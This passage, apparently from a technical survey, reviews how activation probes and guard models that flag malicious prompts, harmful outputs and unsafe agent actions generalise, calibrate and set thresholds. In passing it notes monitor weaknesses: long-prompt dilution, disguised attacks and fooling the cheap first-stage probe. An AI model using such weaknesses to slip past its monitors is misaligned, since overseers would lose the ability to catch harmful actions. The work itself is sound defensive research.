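Leave-one-dataset-out testing is stricter. For each dataset, researchers train a head on all the others and test it on the one they left out. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, applied this test to linear probes that detect malicious prompts, using 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets. The prompts ranged from ordinary questions and business emails to harmful requests and instructions hidden in documents.

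| AUROC | Random split | Dataset left out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

After Fomin merged two similar datasets, 17 remained, and 11 of those were entirely malicious or entirely benign. A probe can get the label right in those 11 by recognising the dataset, and a classifier could identify the dataset from the hidden state 89% of the time. This can explain only part of the gap, which also appeared in datasets with both labels. In one that is half malicious, accuracy fell from 94.5% to 69.1%.

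The AUROC in the last column pools scores from 17 separately trained probes, whose scales may differ slightly, so it could exaggerate the drop. But accuracy on individual datasets, which needs no pooling, also fell by 1 to 25 points. Fomin tried seven standard remedies, and none came close to eliminating the drop.

In a similar test with 29 datasets, David and colleagues found that their best probe's AUROC fell from 0.998 to an average of 0.918. Accuracy varied much more across the left-out datasets (standard deviation 0.25 to 0.30) than across random splits (about 0.01), so the average is a poor predictor of performance on any particular new dataset.

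Training on a single dataset is even riskier. *ForeSight* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) predicted harmful responses from the hidden states at the first generated token, using five datasets. The average F1 was 73 for Llama-3.1-8B and 77 for Qwen3-8B when training and testing used the same dataset, but fell to 52 and 63 on the other four.

Overlap between training and test data doesn't always inflate a result. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) audits probes and guard models that detect rule violations. In its data, 68% of test cases shared a source rule with a training case, but excluding them hardly changed the AUROC (0.956 and 0.962). In one domain the AUROC fell from 0.909 to 0.731, although only 31 cases remained.

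### Synthetic training data and real conversations

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognise conversations where a model's output could have serious consequences, such as those about medical treatment. Stakes differ from the risk of error, since a conversation can be high-stakes even if every answer in it is correct. They trained the probes on conversations written by GPT-4o and tested them on six outside datasets, most of which contain text written by people.

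The best probes, which read Llama-3.3-70B, had an average AUROC above 0.91. This was similar to the scores of language models with 8 to 12 billion weights that McKenzie and colleagues prompted or fine-tuned for the task. A classifier based on word frequencies did much worse, although a probe sometimes reacted to single words. It flagged a question about collecting a food delivery through an emergency exit, but not the same question without the word "emergency".

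At a 1% false-alarm rate, the best probe caught only about 43% of high-stakes conversations, compared with about 55% for the best language model baseline. AUROC can still be high because it averages the detection rate over all false-alarm rates, including many that are far too high for practical use. Real conversations may also be harder to classify, since the test sets left out cases that GPT-4o rated as ambiguous.

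Adding 32 labelled examples from the new setting improved the probes, and with more examples the probes outperformed even the prompted 70B model.

### From short prompts to very long ones

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes work that informed the probes Google DeepMind now uses to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The table shows the share of attacks missed by two probes trained only on short prompts and conversations, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as a prompted judge for comparison.

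| Attacks missed | Linear probe, average over all tokens | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short prompts | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Very long prompts | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Known jailbreaks | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks disguised by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The very long prompts combine a harmful request with whole repositories of code. The linear probe averages over all of this text, which dilutes the request so much that the probe detects almost nothing. The selected probe takes a weighted average over each window of ten tokens and keeps the highest result, so harmless code elsewhere in the prompt has much less effect. A test on short prompts alone would have shown a gap of only five points between the two probes.

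Kramár and colleagues also set their thresholds on data that differed from the test data. Tuning them on the test distribution would have overstated performance on new traffic. When choosing the thresholds, they weighted false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks.

### Agents on an unfamiliar benchmark

*Agent Safety From Within* (Jiao and Anderson, 2026) trained probes to judge complete trajectories of AI agents. As in *TRACES*, a separate frozen model reads the trajectory and supplies the hidden states. The table shows macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the safe and unsafe classes, over six benchmarks. The refined probe combines several layers.

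| Method | All six benchmarks in training | Tested benchmark left out |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, Qwen3-4B | 80.7 | 62.6 |
| Refined probe, Qwen3-4B | 86.2 | 65.7 |
| Linear probe, Llama-3.1-8B | 81.6 | 58.3 |
| Refined probe, Llama-3.1-8B | 85.4 | 63.5 |
| AgentDoG-4B, the best guard model | 62.3 | 61.1 |

Jiao and Anderson didn't retrain the guard model, so its two scores differ only because the second test used more trajectories. Every probe outscored the guard model by at least 18 points on familiar benchmarks. On unfamiliar ones, the largest lead was 4.6 points, and the linear probe on Llama scored below the guard model.

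On the TraceSafe benchmark, the linear probe on Qwen dropped from 77.5 to 41.7, below the score of about 50 expected from random guessing. A badly placed threshold could cause such a low score even if the ranking still contains useful information. Thresholds matter on these benchmarks, since choosing one for each benchmark raised the average scores of the three guard models by 3 to 16 points.

New benchmarks can also contain other kinds of harm. Jiao and Anderson distinguish openly harmful content from unsafe tool use, such as paying an invoice when the user authorised only a review. The direction that separates safe from unsafe cases for harmful content was nearly at right angles to the one for tool use, so a head trained on harmful content may miss unsafe tool use.

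### Checking a score against rollouts

A head can rank steps well on new data even if its scores are wrong as probabilities. If the score is meant to estimate continuation risk, the most direct check is to sample $N$ rollouts from each of many new prefixes and compare the score $r$ with the fraction of rollouts that are unsafe, $\tilde q$. *ProbGuard* does this with 16 rollouts per prefix, where each prefix is the first 5 to 20 tokens of a response. Its risk estimator uses the probabilities of the 50 most likely next tokens at each position rather than hidden states, but the same check works for a head applied at the end of a reasoning step.

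The Brier score is the average of $(r-\tilde q)^2$. For one prefix with true risk $q$, its expected value is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r-\tilde q)^2\big] = (r-q)^2 + \frac{q(1-q)}{N}.$$

The second term is sampling noise, which remains even when the head is perfect. With 16 rollouts and a risk of 0.5, it is 0.0156. Subtracting the mean of $\tilde q(1-\tilde q)/(N-1)$ removes this noise on average.

*ProbGuard* reached a Brier score of 0.0141 on one dataset with Qwen3-8B. On the same data, fractions from 16 rollouts typically differed by 0.071 from those from 128 rollouts. Squaring this difference gives 0.005, so about a third of the Brier score may be noise.

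More rollouts don't correct mistakes by the judge that labels them. *ProbGuard*'s judge flagged 94.4% of unsafe responses and 5.8% of safe ones in a separate test. If those rates hold for every prefix, the average label is

$$0.058 + 0.886\,q,$$

and a prefix with no risk at all appears to have a risk of almost 6%. It is therefore worth checking a sample of the judge's verdicts by hand.

The expected calibration error can hide much of what the Brier score detects. *ProbGuard* compared three inputs for the same task, using Qwen3-8B:

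| Input | Brier score | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Output probabilities | 0.0141 | 0.0249 |
| Text tokens | 0.0159 | 0.0179 |
| Hidden states | 0.0886 | 0.0290 |

The hidden-state version has a typical error of 0.30 on a single prefix (the square root of its Brier score), compared with 0.12 for the output-probability version. Its calibration error is still nearly as low as the others' because errors in opposite directions cancel when they fall into the same bin. The text version did almost as well as the output-probability version, so a calibration test needs a text baseline too.

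An ordinary linear probe did far worse in the main comparison. Its Brier score on the same model and dataset was 0.55, more than twice the 0.25 that a constant guess of 0.5 always gets. A score can't be read as the probability of the outcome we care about just because a sigmoid keeps it between 0 and 1.

### Temperature scaling and what it can't fix

Temperature scaling is a simple way to correct overconfident scores. It converts a score $r$ back to the number that went into the sigmoid, $z = \log\frac{r}{1-r}$, divides it by a constant $T$, and applies the sigmoid again:

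$$r_T = \sigma(z/T).$$

The chosen $T$ minimises cross-entropy loss on labelled steps not used in training. With $T = 2$, a score of 0.95 becomes 0.81 and a score of 0.05 becomes 0.19. A $T$ below 1 moves scores away from 0.5 instead. Neither change affects the AUROC.

A score of 0.5 stays at 0.5 whatever the value of $T$, so temperature scaling can't correct scores that are too low everywhere. McKenzie and colleagues' probes had roughly this problem, mostly underestimating the stakes compared with GPT-4o's labels. Platt scaling, which uses $\sigma(az + b)$, adds an offset $b$ that can raise or lower all the scores.

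The offset also matters when bad steps are rarer in use than in training. Suppose a head is calibrated on data where half the steps are bad, but only one step in 1,000 is bad in practice. If good and bad steps otherwise look the same as before, we have to divide the odds by 999. A score of 0.99, or odds of 99 to 1, then becomes odds of 99 to 999, which is a probability of about 0.09.

A single offset isn't enough to correct the scores from heads trained on balanced branches, such as the one in SAFE-PRO, because the distortion depends on the true risk at each prefix.

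### Good calibration overall, bad calibration within groups

Suppose a head gives a score of 0.3 to 1,000 steps from easy problems and 1,000 from hard ones. If 100 of the easy steps and 500 of the hard ones are bad, then 30% of all the steps are bad, which matches the score, so the overall calibration error is zero. But the score is 0.2 too high for the easy steps and 0.2 too low for the hard ones.

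Temperature scaling and other corrections that use only the score can't help here, because the two groups have the same score. The correction also has to use group membership, for example by fitting a separate offset for each group.

Differences this large occur in real data. In Fomin's leave-one-dataset-out test on Llama, a threshold of 0.5 flagged 0.4% of the prompts in one harmless dataset and 17.4% of the business emails in another. The average over all harmless prompts was 6.8%, which is far from both rates. McKenzie and colleagues also found that calibration varied between datasets and was particularly poor for conversations about mental health.

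For a risk head, it is probably most useful to group steps by problem difficulty, position in the trace, trace length, topic and source of the request. Each group needs enough data, because with 50 steps and a true rate of 30%, the observed rate has a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points, so smaller gaps could easily be noise.

### Why most alarms can be false

Even a threshold with a low false-alarm rate can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a head works as well on reasoning steps as the best high-stakes probe did on conversations, catching 43% of bad steps at a 1% false-alarm rate. If one step in 1,000 is bad, 100,000 steps would give these results:

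| | Steps | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Bad steps | 100 | 43 |
| Good steps | 99,900 | 999 |
| Total | 100,000 | 1,042 |

Only 43 of the 1,042 alarms (about 4%) are true. Raising detection to 55% would increase that share to only about 5%. For half of the alarms to be true at 43% detection, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.04%. Measuring such a low rate takes a lot of data, since even 10,000 good steps would produce only about four false alarms.

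Published test sets can make this problem easy to miss. McKenzie and colleagues use equal numbers of positive and negative examples, as does *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026). A balanced set is fine for measuring AUROC or detection at a fixed false-alarm rate, but the share of alarms that are correct depends on how common positives are. For the head in the table, that share would be 98% on a balanced test set.

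### Setting the threshold for a whole trace

If an alarm at any step stops the trace, every step gives a safe trace another chance to be stopped by mistake. With 50 steps and an independent 1% chance of a false alarm at each, the probability of at least one is

$$1 - 0.99^{50} \approx 0.39.$$

About 39% of safe traces would be flagged. To keep that share at 1%, the false-positive rate per step would have to be about 0.02%.

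Errors within a trace are unlikely to be independent, because its steps share a prompt and most of their context. If false alarms tend to occur in the same traces, fewer traces are flagged. Suppose that false alarms occur only in the 5% of safe traces that discuss a dangerous topic, and that each step in those traces has a 20% chance of a false alarm. The average rate per step is still 1%, but only about 5% of safe traces are flagged. If all 50 steps in a trace always gave the same result, only 1% of safe traces would be flagged.

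The 1% rate per step is therefore not enough to work out the rate per trace. In *E-valuator*, Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025) avoid the problem by calibrating on whole traces:

1. Collect traces that ended well and played no part in training.
2. Record the highest risk score in each.
3. Set the threshold so that only the permitted share of these maxima exceeds it.

This works however the errors within a trace are correlated, as long as new traces resemble the ones used for calibration. The threshold also has to be slightly higher to allow for sampling luck. With 1,000 good traces and a 1% limit, a threshold at the eleventh-highest trace maximum would let exactly ten traces exceed it. To be 95% sure that the true rate is at most 1%, the threshold has to be at the fifth-highest maximum. With fewer than 299 good traces, no finite threshold gives that assurance.

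This procedure is still needed after the scores are calibrated. Calibration makes a score match how often steps or traces with that score turn out badly, but it doesn't limit the false-alarm rate, which is the share of good traces that ever cross the threshold. When Sadhuka and colleagues recalibrated scores with isotonic regression, which fits a curve that never decreases, the false-alarm rate still exceeded its limit.

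A threshold on the highest score can miss a trace in which many steps score only slightly high. Sadhuka and colleagues therefore also trained a classifier at each step on all the scores so far, and thresholded its output the same way. On a set of questions that require several facts, with a high false-alarm limit of 40%, this caught 78% of failed runs and wrongly flagged 31% of successful ones, compared with 36% and 12% for thresholding the original scores. They tested the method on scores from language model judges and a process reward model, but it needs only a sequence of scores, so it could also be applied to those from a risk head.

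Long traces need particular care because they have more steps, and so more chances for a high score. Kramár and colleagues tested a probe that adds up the highest values of 20 learned features across a prompt. It flagged 1.1% of short harmless prompts and 82.1% of very long ones. If trace lengths vary widely, a good average could hide such a failure, and separate thresholds for short and long traces would prevent this.

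### A cheap filter followed by a stronger check

A head raises so many false alarms that it is more useful for deciding what to check than for blocking answers by itself. Its main advantage is that it needs little extra computation. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, compared monitors at Anthropic that detect prompts seeking help with biological weapons. The figures below give each monitor's computation as a share of the main model's, and some are only illustrative because the model's architecture is confidential.

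| Monitor | Added computation |
|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.1% |
| Linear probe after an added question | 3% |
| Main model with a retrained final layer | 4.25% |
| Separate classifiers of four sizes | 0.6%, 2%, 9% and 25% |

The best linear probe without an added question uses the highest value of a running average that favours recent tokens. Its performance fell between that of the 2% and 9% classifiers. The probe with an added question did about equally well, so prompting gave no clear benefit here despite using about 30 times the compute. Retraining the final layer worked about as well as the 25% classifier.

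In a two-stage system, the second monitor sees only what the first passes on. If the first costs $c_1$ and passes on a fraction $f$ of harmless inputs to a second that costs $c_2$, the average cost is about

$$c_1 + f\,c_2.$$

If the probe uses 0.1% of the main model's computation, the second monitor is as large as the main model, and $f$ = 5%, the two monitors together use 5.1% of the main model's computation instead of 100%. Cunningham and colleagues report that such systems reduce computation more than tenfold without a significant loss of performance. Kramár and colleagues combined their selected probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination made fewer weighted errors than Flash alone and used about one fiftieth of the computation, although the error bars were wide.

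A second monitor can also remove most of the false alarms. Suppose it confirms 90% of the true alarms in the earlier example and 1% of the false ones. About 39 true and 10 false alarms remain, so nearly 80% are true. This assumes the second monitor doesn't make the same mistakes as the first. If both flag harmless steps about dangerous topics, the improvement will be smaller.

The second monitor can't catch the 57 bad steps that the head never flagged, so the head's threshold should be much looser than one for blocking answers. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that a false-alarm rate of 20% to 40% can be acceptable when an alarm only triggers another check. An attacker can also get past both monitors by fooling just the head, and Cunningham and colleagues did not test their probes against such attacks.

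The calibration and the thresholds need checking again whenever the base model, the prompt format or the kind of request changes. Updating the trace threshold is relatively easy because it needs only a few hundred recent good traces. Measuring detection is harder because bad traces are rare. The labelled sample should include both traces the head flags and a random sample of those it lets through, because flagged traces alone can't show which bad traces it misses.
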